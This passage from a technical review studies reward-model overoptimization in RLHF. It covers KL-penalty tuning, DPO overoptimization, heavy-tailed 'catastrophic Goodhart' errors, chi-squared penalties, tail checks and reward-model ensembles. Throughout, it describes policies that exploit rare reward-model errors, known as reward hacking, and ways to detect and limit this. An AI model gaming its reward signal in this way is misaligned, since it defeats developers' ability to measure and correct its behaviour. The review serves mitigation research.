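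The researchers compared four methods under this limit: best-of-n, PPO, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each response against others to the same prompt, and DPO (direct preference optimization), which fits the policy directly to comparisons. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer harmful prompts safely and a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. The table gives each method's highest gain across the settings tried, within about 9 nats for safety and 8 for summaries.

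| Method | Safety: gain (share of the 2.764 limit) | Summaries: gain (share of the 0.387 limit) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 (98%) | 0.385 (99%) |
| GRPO | 2.117 (77%) | 0.282 (73%) |
| PPO | 2.084 (75%) | 0.214 (55%) |
| DPO | 1.690 (61%) | 0.218 (56%) |

PPO's two best summarization runs were noisy, and without them its best gain is 0.187. Best-of-n comes close to the limit but needs almost 10,000 responses per prompt at the largest distances, which is impractical for a deployed model.

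Ziegler and colleagues had seen a similar gap in 2019. They trained a 124-million-parameter policy on a reward for which they could estimate the best possible policy. After 2 million samples, PPO was well short of that optimum, and further training closed most of the gap.

The 2026 sweep suggests that λ is often not the main problem. On the safety task, changing λ from 0.003 to 0.02 moved GRPO's best gain only from 2.05 to 2.10, while two runs with identical listed settings differed by 0.20. For PPO, tripling the learning rate cut the gain from 1.91 to 0.92. On summaries, λ had a clearer effect. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.07 increased GRPO's gain from 0.225 to 0.282 within the same range of distances.

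This agrees with Gao's finding that the penalty raises the proxy reward at a given distance. Here too, all the gains in the table are in the reward that the methods were optimizing, so a method that gets closer to the limit may just be better at finding the reward model's errors.

### How a small λ magnifies reward errors

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compared a policy trained perfectly on the gold reward with one trained perfectly on the proxy. The proxy-trained policy's probability for each response equals the gold-trained policy's probability multiplied by exp(error/λ) and then renormalized, where the error is the proxy reward minus the gold reward. When the proxy overrates a response, the multiplier grows exponentially with both the error and 1/λ.

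The overrated answer in the example has an error of 6, so its multiplier is e⁶ ≈ 400 at λ = 1 and e²⁴, or about 26 billion, at λ = 0.25. Training on the gold reward would give an average gold reward of 0.64 at λ = 1 and 0.97 at λ = 0.25. The gap between gold and proxy training grows from 0.04 to 3.49 over the same change in λ.

The gap stops growing at 4, the difference between the best and worst gold rewards, once the bad answer has nearly all the probability. The result also assumes a perfect optimizer, and the researchers did not test it by training policies on flawed rewards. Ordinary PPO runs fall short of the optimum for the proxy, so they may exploit its errors less than the formula implies.

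A reward model can have very large errors that the labels don't reveal if some kinds of responses are never compared with each other. Suppose labelers compare refusals only with refusals, and helpful answers only with helpful answers. Adding 10 to the score of every refusal would then leave the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, so the reward model could fit the labels perfectly and still push the policy toward refusing everything. Comparing some refusals with helpful answers would fix this. A smaller KL weight λ would make it worse, because the policy could move further toward refusing.

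### Methods without a separate reward model

DPO starts from the same solution. In the rearranged formula, the λ log Z term is the same for two responses to one prompt, so it cancels from the difference in their rewards. Substituting that difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives

P(a labeler prefers y to y′) = σ(λ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − λ log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′))).

The developer fits the policy itself to the comparisons, and λ still controls how far it moves.

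Overoptimization can still occur without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of λ, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the KL distance grew, the win rate generally rose and then fell, much as the gold reward did in Gao's experiments. The smallest model reached the largest KL distances, and its win rate began to fall almost at once. The win rate fell less with IPO, whose loss sets a fixed target for the margin between the two responses, and at 6.9 billion parameters IPO showed little or no decline.

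With a small λ, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best after only a quarter of the comparisons, and training on the rest made them worse, which is a large waste for someone with few labels. How accurately a DPO policy ranked pairs of responses also barely predicted its win rate, so a developer using these methods has to judge generated responses to find when performance peaks.

### Does the penalty reduce the number of labels needed?

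In theory, a KL penalty can make the loss from reward-model errors shrink faster as comparisons are added. Without a penalty, a small error in the reward model can flip the choice between two responses, and the loss is about as large as the error. With a penalty of strength λ, the best policy changes smoothly as the rewards change, so a small error Δ causes a loss of only about Δ²/λ. Reward errors typically shrink as 1/√n with n comparisons, so the loss shrinks as about 1/√n without the penalty and 1/n with it.

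Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, used this to show that coming within ε of the best value of the penalized objective takes on the order of 1/(λε) comparisons, instead of 1/ε². With λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000, before multiplying by constant factors. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general. The constant factors can be large. One of them is e^B for rewards between 0 and B, which is about 150 when B is 5.

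Their procedure collects comparisons between the reference policy's responses, trains an intermediate policy on them, and then collects the remaining comparisons from that policy. The theorem is therefore partly an argument for a second round of labeling. According to *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025), later work also reached the 1/ε rate with a fixed dataset, provided the data cover the responses the best policy would give.

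In the theorem, success means getting close to π*, which is designed to stay near the reference policy. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) showed that the saving disappears if the penalty is only a means of approximating the best policy without one, because λ then has to shrink along with ε and the 1/ε² rate returns. If λ is very large, the reference policy is already nearly optimal under the penalized objective, so no data are needed. Liu studied sequential decisions in which each sample shows how an environment responds, but the same reasoning applies to comparisons.

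For a language model, the penalty can reduce reward by up to λ log(1/p), where p is the reference policy's probability of giving the best response. If p is one in a million, log(1/p) is 13.8, and guaranteeing a loss of no more than 0.1 requires a λ of about 0.007. This λ is far below ε = 0.1, so the faster rate offers no advantage, and much of the theoretical saving comes from accepting a larger loss of reward.

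Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, points out that matching the whole distribution π* is harder than identifying the best response. If the reward model only has to rank the best response first, the number of comparisons needed grows with log(1/ε), so each tenfold improvement in precision adds a fixed number of labels. The proof assumes that for every prompt the best response is better than all others by a minimum margin. Near-ties are common in writing and advice, so the result is probably of little use there.

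### Recipes that drop the penalty or move the reference

*DAPO* (2025), a recipe for training models to reason at length, omits the KL penalty on the stated grounds that such models have to move far from their starting point anyway. It also had no learned reward model whose scores could become unreliable, because its reward was a rule that gave 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. Both are weak reasons to drop the penalty when the reward comes from a limited number of human comparisons.

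Results differ even for reasoning. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without the penalty, and a λ of just 0.0001 prevented this. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) kept the penalty to preserve variety and stability over long runs. It periodically replaced the reference policy with a recent snapshot of the policy and restarted the optimizer, so that the penalty would not stall progress. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also used a moving reference while training a model to give shorter answers. If the policy changed too quickly, it learned to stop early and lost its ability to reason.

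Resets also helped in RLHF. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), they worked better than using a smaller λ from the start, and better than keeping the original reference and dividing λ by 2, 3 and so on in successive rounds. One fully converged round multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/λ), so k rounds with resets multiply them by exp(kr/λ), as would a single round with λ/k. Resetting the reference and dividing λ therefore have the same optimum, and the difference in results must come from the path that training takes. The researchers attribute it to resets holding the policy near a good region found in the previous round. This fits the result from Ackermann and colleagues, who got much of their improvement by measuring the penalty against a recent policy.

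But after each reset, the penalty no longer counts the policy's divergence from earlier references. In the three-answer example, four rounds at λ = 1, each run to convergence, would produce the policy in the λ = 0.25 column, which gives the bad answer 88% of the time. A developer who resets the reference without collecting new labels should keep measuring the KL divergence from the policy whose responses people compared.

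### Choosing the reference policy

A better reference policy reduces the KL distance needed to reach good responses. Giving a particular good response every time requires a KL distance of 13.8 nats if the reference policy gives it once in a million samples, but 4.6 nats if the reference policy gives it once in a hundred.

The trained policy also inherits the reference policy's faults. When Ziegler and colleagues started from the plain pretrained model, their policy copied whole sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts 71% of the time. Starting from a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries reduced that to 6%. But the first policy's summaries were accurate in 26 of 30 cases, compared with 11 of 30 for the second, which paraphrased badly, as the fine-tuned model had done before any reinforcement learning. Closely reading a few dozen responses from each candidate reference model can reveal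 such habits before the developer uses any labels.

### Setting λ

A reasonable first step is to scale the reward model's scores to a variance of 1 on the reference policy's responses. For a target distance of K nats, the formula for normally distributed rewards then gives a starting value of λ = 1/√(2K). A target of 8 nats gives λ = 0.25. The target should be somewhat below the measured peak.

The formula also predicts that halving λ will quadruple the distance. In the summarization runs by Stiennon and colleagues, a policy with half the KL weight of another ended five times as far away. For very small weights, the formula gives distances that a run may never reach, such as 50 nats for λ = 0.1 and more than 500 for λ = 0.03. At these weights, the distance probably depends more on the length of training than on λ.

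Monteiro Paes and colleagues offer a way to compare values of λ before any training. The developer draws about 1,000 responses per prompt from the reference policy and scores them with the reward model. The same samples can be reused for every λ, with each response weighted by exp(r/λ). The weighted average of the scores, minus the plain average, estimates the gain at that λ, and the same weights give the KL distance. If a second reward model serves as the gold standard, averaging its scores using the same weights predicts the gold reward.

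This method can miss the errors that matter most. The reference policy gives the overrated answer in the example once in 1,000 times, so a set of 1,000 samples has a 37% chance of missing it. The predicted gold reward at λ = 0.25 would then be 0.97 instead of −2.52. The estimated distance also cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of samples, which is 6.9 nats for 1,000. The estimates are therefore useful for ruling out a poor reward model or a needlessly large λ, but they cannot show that a small λ is safe.

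The final choice of λ requires real training runs at values spaced by factors of two or three, with the gold reward plotted against the KL distance each run reached. If runs with the same λ reach very different KL distances, a controller like the one from 2019 makes them easier to compare. Changing the optimizer or reward model, including switching to an ensemble, requires a new search.

λ is probably too low if the KL divergence keeps climbing without leveling off, or if the proxy reward rises while people or a second reward model see no improvement. Repeated phrases across unrelated prompts are another warning, as in the summaries from the policy that Stiennon and colleagues pushed to 250 nats. Lambert adds that a very large KL divergence can also mean a bug. If the proxy reward jumps while the divergence hardly moves, the policy may have found a rare but enormous scoring error, and with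 such heavy-tailed errors a larger λ may not help.

When λ is too high, the divergence and the proxy reward both level off early, and people prefer the policy to the reference only slightly more than half the time. In a sweep, the run with the smallest λ has the highest gold reward, which means the peak is at a still smaller λ. A poor reward model can also cause weak gains, and best-of-n sampling can help distinguish the two causes. Best-of-16 on the reference policy, for example, corresponds to a divergence of 1.8 nats and needs no training. If it clearly improves the gold reward and the trained policy does not, the problem is λ or another training setting. If neither improves it, the reward model is the more likely problem, and changing λ will not fix it.

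## Reward errors that a KL penalty does not contain

A policy can stay very close to its reference policy and still exploit a mistake in the reward model. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's responses, so a large change in the probability of one rare response may hardly affect it.

Suppose the reference policy gives a certain response with probability 0.000001, and training raises this to 0.01 while making every other response slightly less likely. The KL divergence is

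0.01 · log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 · log(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats.

Suppose a fine-tuned policy gives one particular response 1% of the time, up from one in a million under the reference policy, and is otherwise unchanged. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.08, less than half that of best-of-2 sampling. If rewards under the reference policy were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, no policy at that distance could raise the average reward by more than about 0.4. But if the reward model mistakenly gives that one response a score of 1,000, the average proxy reward rises by about 10, while the penalty at a KL weight of λ = 0.25 is only 0.02. People comparing the two policies would notice almost no difference, because the other 99% of responses are the same as before.

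### Light and heavy tails

How far such exploits can go depends on the tail of the reward distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of a score above x falls as x grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if

e^(sx) · P(score > x)

grows without limit for every s > 0. The tail then falls more slowly than any exponential. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, while a tail that falls as 1/x³ is heavy.

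The main proof raises the total probability of all responses that score above a threshold t to 1/t. This adds at least about 1 to the average reward, however high the threshold is. The table shows how much KL divergence this increase requires.

| Threshold t | Heavy tail, 1/t³ | Light tail, e^(−t) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.37 nats | 0.67 nats |
| 100 | 0.08 nats | 0.94 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.01 nats | 0.99 nats |

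When the tail is heavy, the KL divergence needed for a given gain in reward shrinks toward zero as the threshold rises. This holds for a gain of any size, so some policy can reach any target reward within any KL limit. If true utility has a light tail, any gain in utility must shrink to zero as the KL divergence does. Some policies can therefore reach arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no gain in utility. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

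The result is much better if the error has a light tail and is independent of true utility. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by exp(utility/λ) · exp(error/λ). Independence lets the two factors act separately, so utility rises as if the error did not exist. If utility is normally distributed with variance σ², it rises by σ²/λ, and a weaker penalty brings more of it. (An exponential tail is a borderline case, because the penalized objective has no finite maximum once λ is small enough.)

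The problem can also arise without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues also studied keeping only the responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, expected utility returns to the reference policy's average if the errors are heavy-tailed, but it can grow without limit if they are independent and have sufficiently light tails.

Holding the KL divergence at a target does not help with heavy-tailed errors either. Kwa and colleagues expect that a policy at a fixed KL divergence would raise its score most easily by making its rare exploits more extreme and letting its other responses get worse.

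But the theorems show only that such policies exist. Training may not find them, because reinforcement learning can reinforce a response only after the policy has produced it. A policy that still behaved like its reference would have about a 26% chance of producing a given one-in-a-million response within 300,000 samples, the length of the longer runs by Ackermann and colleagues. The risk is greater if the reward model overrates many such responses.

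### What real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models, the 7-billion-parameter Starling and one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. The Pythia-based model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 short texts generated by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

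Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, a separate search changed a text token by token to raise Starling's score. The best text it found was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, and the average reward would rise by only about 0.026. If rewards were normally distributed, a policy with the same KL divergence could raise the average reward by about five standard deviations.

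Consistent with the earlier evidence, *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports that the upper tails of reward scores closely followed a normal curve across prompts and models, even where the rest of the distribution was skewed. Catastrophic Goodhart therefore looks like a danger under certain conditions rather than what happens in ordinary RLHF. But any search covers only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and a policy in training may reach texts that neither sampling nor a short search finds.

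A reward model with light-tailed errors can still be overoptimized, as Gao's experiments show. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happens because real errors depend on response quality. In one of their examples, the reward model makes large errors on responses of middling quality and none on the rest. Selecting for very high scores then picks mostly middling responses whose errors happen to raise their scores, and true quality never gets more than one standard deviation above average.

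*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) found signs of a similar pattern in 2,878 problem-model pairs, each with 10,000 scored responses. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the spread of the scores suggested that incorrect ones could dominate among the highest scores. *Whether or Where?* (2026) gives the general rule for best-of-n. At extreme scores, the group of responses with the heaviest tail dominates. If the tails are equally heavy, the group with the widest spread dominates, and true reward decides only if the spreads are also equal.

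Suppose correct and incorrect responses are equally common and their scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and standard deviation of 1 for correct responses, and a mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1.5 for incorrect ones. Then 64% of the responses that score above 2 are correct, but only half of those above 3 and fewer than 1% of those above 6. Weakening the KL penalty also favors incorrect responses. At λ = 1, the best policy for the proxy gives correct responses 59% of the time, while at λ = 0.25 it gives about 400 incorrect responses for every correct one.

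### Penalties that cost more for rare responses

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, minus 1:

χ² = E[π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1], with y drawn from π.

In the opening example, the ratio for the exploited response is 10,000 and its logarithm is only 9.2. The KL divergence is 0.08 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100.

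Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, show why this matters for true reward. They call a reward a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive on the reference policy's behavior, and they say reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward below the reference policy's. They prove that

(gain in true reward)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [(gain in proxy reward)/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

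where both standard deviations come from the reference policy. This leads them to subtract √χ² from the proxy reward, with a weight of σ_proxy · √(1 − r²). The less the proxy correlates with the true reward, the stronger the penalty.

In the opening example, suppose the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 and the score of 1,000 is the reward model's only error. The error adds 1 to the proxy's variance, so σ_proxy is √2 and r is 1/√2. The proxy gain is then 10/√2 ≈ 7.07 and the penalty term is √(0.5 · 100) ≈ 7.07, so the bound guarantees a gain of zero, which is correct. However, a developer has to estimate r, and 99.9% of the time a sample of 1,000 responses would not include this error. The correlation would then look perfect, and the recommended penalty would be zero.

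*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses the chi-squared divergence to limit how much accuracy a reward model can lose as the policy moves away from the reference policy. If the reward model's typical error on the reference policy's responses is ε, its average error on another policy's responses is at most ε√(1 + χ²), up to a constant, where χ² is the divergence between the two policies. With a suitably weighted chi-squared penalty, the number of comparisons needed to match a good policy depends on how well the labeled responses cover that policy, whereas methods such as DPO need coverage of every policy that training might produce.

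If rewards span a range R, the best policy under a KL penalty alone can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to exp(R/λ). Adding a chi-squared penalty limits the factor to roughly 1 + R/λ. At λ = 1, the best policy under a KL penalty alone would give the response with the false score of 1,000 almost every time. With the chi-squared penalty added, it would give that response about 0.1% of the time.

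The difference remains when both policies are equally far from the reference. The next table uses the three answers from the earlier KL penalty example, with gold rewards of 0, 1 and −3. The chi-squared column uses half the divergence defined above, as Huang and colleagues do.

| | KL penalty, λ = 0.25 | KL penalty, λ = 0.465 | Chi-squared penalty, λ = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vague answer | 0.3% | 12.9% | 0% |
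| Good answer | 11.8% | 73.5% | 99.0% |
| Overrated bad answer | 87.9% | 13.6% | 1.0% |
| Average gold reward | −2.52 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 5.80 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The chi-squared penalty does so well here because the overrated answer is rare and the good one is common. It would hold back a rare good answer just as much.

### What the stronger penalties have achieved

Huang and colleagues built the idea into DPO by replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on comparisons of Reddit summaries and used GPT-4o to judge the results against a baseline. An epoch is one pass through the comparisons.

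| λ | Epochs | Win rate with chi-squared | Win rate with DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The new method's performance fell far less with long training and a small λ. But the two methods' best results differed by only 0.7 percentage points, less than the standard error. Someone who tuned DPO well would have gained little from switching, so these results are not evidence that the new method needs fewer labels.

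Laidlaw and colleagues found a similarly small difference in RLHF, using a larger reward model as the gold standard. With the best weight for each penalty, the median gold reward over five runs was 16.94 for chi-squared and 16.81 for KL, compared with 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 for training without a penalty. The standard deviation across the KL runs was 0.27, about twice the gap between the two penalties. Almost all the improvement over training without a penalty came from using a well-tuned penalty of either kind.

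What the penalty measured mattered more where actions have lasting consequences. In a simulator of insulin dosing, penalizing individual doses gave no improvement over the reference policy, because slightly smaller doses added up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalizing both the doses and the situations the policy reached cut the loss by about a third, with either KL or chi-squared. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single response but differ for an agent that takes many steps.

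The probability ratio for such situations has to come from a separately trained network. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that Laidlaw's policies still reached situations the reference policy never did, because this network had received too few updates, and that more training reduced the problem. Their method optimizes for the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. In tests that included RLHF with a 70-million-parameter proxy, it improved worst-case results and was competitive on the actual true reward.

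Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, extended the theory to Rényi divergences, a family that includes log(1 + χ²). They proved that limiting any Rényi divergence of order above 1 keeps the reward gain finite for a broad class of heavy tails, but not for power laws such as 1/x³. For power laws, a chi-squared limit is enough if the variance is finite, since the gain cannot exceed σ√χ². In their experiments, these penalties kept proxy and gold rewards closer together than KL did. However, public reward models looked roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they had to make the rewards heavy-tailed or attack the reward model.

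Best-of-n has a similar built-in safeguard, because it cannot raise any response's probability by more than a factor of n. Raising the probability of a one-in-a-million response to 1% takes an n of about 10,000.

A simpler remedy is to cap the scores. With a cap of 5, the false score of 1,000 in the opening example adds only 0.05 to the average reward. The cap loses little information, because a lead of 5 already predicts that 99.3% of labelers will prefer the response. But it doesn't correct moderate errors like the one in the three-answer example. Kwa and colleagues also warn that it can distort tasks whose true rewards are heavy-tailed, such as trading stocks.

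### Checking a reward model's tail

Checking the tail takes computation but few labels. The developer scores many responses from the reference policy, subtracts each prompt's average score, and plots the logarithm of the fraction of scores above x against x. An exponential tail gives a straight line, a normal tail bends downward, and a heavy tail flattens.

The Hill estimator measures how heavy the tail is by averaging how far the logarithms of the top K scores lie above the logarithm of a cutoff score. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) explains that a small K makes the estimate noisy, while a large K brings in scores from the body of the distribution. If the tail is heavy like a power law's, the estimate should settle at a positive value over a range of K. The estimate for Starling's scores on the Llama texts did not settle.

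Tail estimates from small samples can be very misleading. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) measured the tails of toxicity scores using an index that is positive for power-law tails and zero for exponential ones. Adding noise to a model seemed to raise the index by 0.28 when measured with 2,000 prompts, but the difference was 0.009 with 30,000. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.10 takes about 1,570 scores above the threshold for each model, or about 31,000 prompts if the threshold is the 95th percentile.

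Restricting scores to the range from 0 to 1 can also make a tail look heavier than it is. Zhou's toxicity probabilities gave tail indices of 0.9 to 1.2, which would mean very heavy tails, but the logit transformation log(s/(1 − s)) lowered them to between −0.18 and 0. A developer should therefore estimate the index from the reward model's raw scores, not from preference probabilities. An index of zero does not prove that a tail is light in Kwa's sense, because some heavy-tailed distributions, such as the lognormal, also have an index of zero.

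Even 30,000 samples would miss a one-in-a-million response 97% of the time. The developer can look for such responses with a token-by-token search like Kwa's, and can watch for them during training. Once the policy produces an exploit 1% of the time, a batch of 300 responses has a 95% chance of containing it. The average score and the KL divergence may still look normal, so the developer should read the highest-scoring responses in each batch and those whose probability has risen most. People can also compare the top-scoring responses with average ones for the same prompts. This takes a few dozen labels and also catches the light-tailed errors that a tail plot cannot show.

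## Training several reward models and combining their scores

Comparing the scores of several reward models trained on the same labels can help identify high scores that are mistakes, which a single model's scores can't do. The models tend to score a response similarly when the labels settle how good it is and differently when they don't, so a high score from one model and a low score from another is a reason to doubt the high score. Researchers call such a group an ensemble and each model in it a member. Adding members requires more computing power but no more labels.

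### Building an ensemble

The simplest way to get different members is to fine-tune the same pretrained model several times with different random seeds. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five members this way. The seeds changed only the starting weights of the layer that outputs the score and the order of the training data. Each member was trained on all the labels, because a model trained on fewer makes more errors. Dividing 10,000 labels among five members would leave 2,000 for each, about the number at which Gao's reward models did little better than chance.

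The next step is to make the members' scores comparable. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so each member's scores for a prompt can include a different arbitrary constant. Suppose one member scores two responses 1 and 3, and another scores them 12 and 10. The lower score always comes from the first member, so taking the minimum ignores the second member's opposite ranking. The spread between members is also uninformative, because it mostly reflects the constants. Only the ranking by the mean is unaffected, because the constants add the same amount to every response's average.

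Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) fixed this during training in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a term to the loss for each comparison. The term is 0.01 times the square of the sum of the two scores, which pulls that sum toward zero. If the members are already trained, a developer could instead take each member's average score over a fixed sample of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt, and subtract it from that member's scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026) point out in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that a single correction for the whole dataset is not enough, because the constants differ from prompt to prompt. The members' scores also need a common scale, or the member with the widest spread will dominate.

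The last step is to choose a rule that turns the k scores r₁, …, r_k into one. The most common rules are the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

r̄ − κ · (1/k) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²,

where r̄ is the mean and κ is the uncertainty weight. The sum divided by k is the variance of the members' scores. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the median, and the mean minus the standard deviation.

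The table applies these rules to three answers, with five members and κ = 0.5.

| | Members' scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound answer | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.998 |
| Disputed answer | 4, 4, 4, 4, −1 | 3.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Unanimously overrated answer | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The mean and the median rank the disputed answer above the sound one, while the minimum and the variance penalty favor the sound one. Favoring the sound answer is better if the dissenting member's low score reflects a real flaw in the disputed answer, and worse if that score is a mistake. When all five members wrongly give an answer a 4, every rule ranks it above the sound answer, and the variance penalty has no effect because the members agree.

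The effect of the variance penalty also depends on the scale of the scores. With κ below about 0.25, the disputed answer would score higher. Halving every score halves the means but divides the variances by four, so the sound and disputed answers would be practically tied at κ = 0.5. A value of κ from another experiment is therefore useful only if the rewards have the same scale.

### Members that differ only by seed

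Coste and colleagues repeated Gao's design with public models. A 7-billion-parameter gold model, fitted to human preferences, labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. To imitate disagreement among human labelers, they flipped 25% of the labels in one version of the data. They trained reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, then used them for best-of-n with n up to 12,500 (8.4 nats of KL divergence) and for 3,000 steps of PPO on a 1.4-billion-parameter policy.

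When each reward model had 44 million parameters, best-of-n sampling with an ensemble reached a final gold reward about 30% higher than the average for a single model. With 25% of the labels flipped, it was about 75% higher. Combining the scores by taking the minimum or penalizing variance showed no overoptimization in either case, but taking the mean led to overoptimization on the noisy labels.

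The percentages make the gain look larger than it was, because a percentage gain in reward depends on which score counts as zero, and that choice is arbitrary here. In head-to-head comparisons by gold score at n = 12,500, the ensembles with noisy labels beat the single models on about 58% of prompts, and the three rules were within half a percentage point of one another. The advantage was larger for reward models with 1.3 billion parameters, where the mean won 72.3% of the time and the variance penalty 73.8%.

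The choice of rule mattered more in PPO. On noisy labels with 7-million-parameter members, policies trained with the variance penalty beat those trained with single models 59.0% of the time, compared with 50.8% for policies trained with the mean. With 1.3-billion-parameter members, the rates were 63.1% and 56.2%. The variance among members' scores on noisy labels grew about 2.5-fold during training with the mean, but only about 20% with a variance penalty of κ = 0.1. This suggests that the policy trained with the mean was moving toward responses that some members overrated, and that the penalty removed the reward for doing so.

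Four or five ensemble members seem to be enough. Performance improved noticeably from three members to four, but in most cases hardly at all from four to five. Most reasonable values of κ worked about equally well. Training five models and keeping the one with the lowest validation loss does not give the same benefit. Among the five 44-million-parameter models trained on clean labels, the one with the highest loss did not overoptimize, while some with lower losses did.

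Coste and colleagues also varied the number of labels and found that ensembles improved the gold reward on top of the gains from more data. They published these results only as a chart without values, which is too coarse to calculate how many labels the ensembles saved. The chart also shows the reward after a fixed amount of optimization instead of at its peak, which would exaggerate the saving.

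If the 30% gain were a gain in peak reward, then according to the √(ln M) curve from Aouad and colleagues, it would match the effect of raising the baseline's labels from 46,000 to about 76 million. It is implausible that five random seeds could have such a large effect. A more reasonable conclusion is that the ensembles protected against careless over-training, and that their effect on the peak, and so on the number of labels needed, is unknown.

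### Members that differ from pretraining onward

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google used human labels to test whether ensembles work better when their members differ more deeply. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which also changed the sample of text they learned from. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

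The five reward models in a pretrain ensemble each start from a different pretraining run, while those in a fine-tune ensemble all start from the same one, as in Coste and colleagues' work. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without factual errors. For the news task, the reward models learned from labels on individual examples rather than from comparisons.

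The 25 models for a task had nearly the same accuracy on held-out labels. The 3-billion-parameter models for Reddit summaries, for instance, averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But the models often disagreed about which response was best. When two of them each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one 57% of the time if they came from the same pretraining run and 40% if they did not.

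The disagreement showed how much of a high score was error. When one reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, the average score rose by 2.21 on that model, 1.96 on models that shared its pretraining, and 1.68 on models with different pretraining. By the last measure, about a quarter of the apparent gain was spurious, and scores from models with the same pretraining revealed less than half of that error. Larger reward models did not close the gap.

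The next table shows how often the chosen response beat one from the reference policy when scores were combined by taking their mean. The judge was a reward model built on T5-XXL, a larger T5 model, and trained on the same human labels.

| Task | Member size | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
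| | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant, best of 32 | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Pretrain ensembles did best in every row, and fine-tune ensembles got roughly half of their advantage. The rule for combining scores mattered less than how the members differed. With 3-billion-parameter members on Reddit summaries, the pretrain ensemble reached 88.3% with its worst rule, the minimum, while the fine-tune ensemble reached 87.3% with its best rule, the mean. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it. The cautious rules did slightly better only on summaries with the smaller members.

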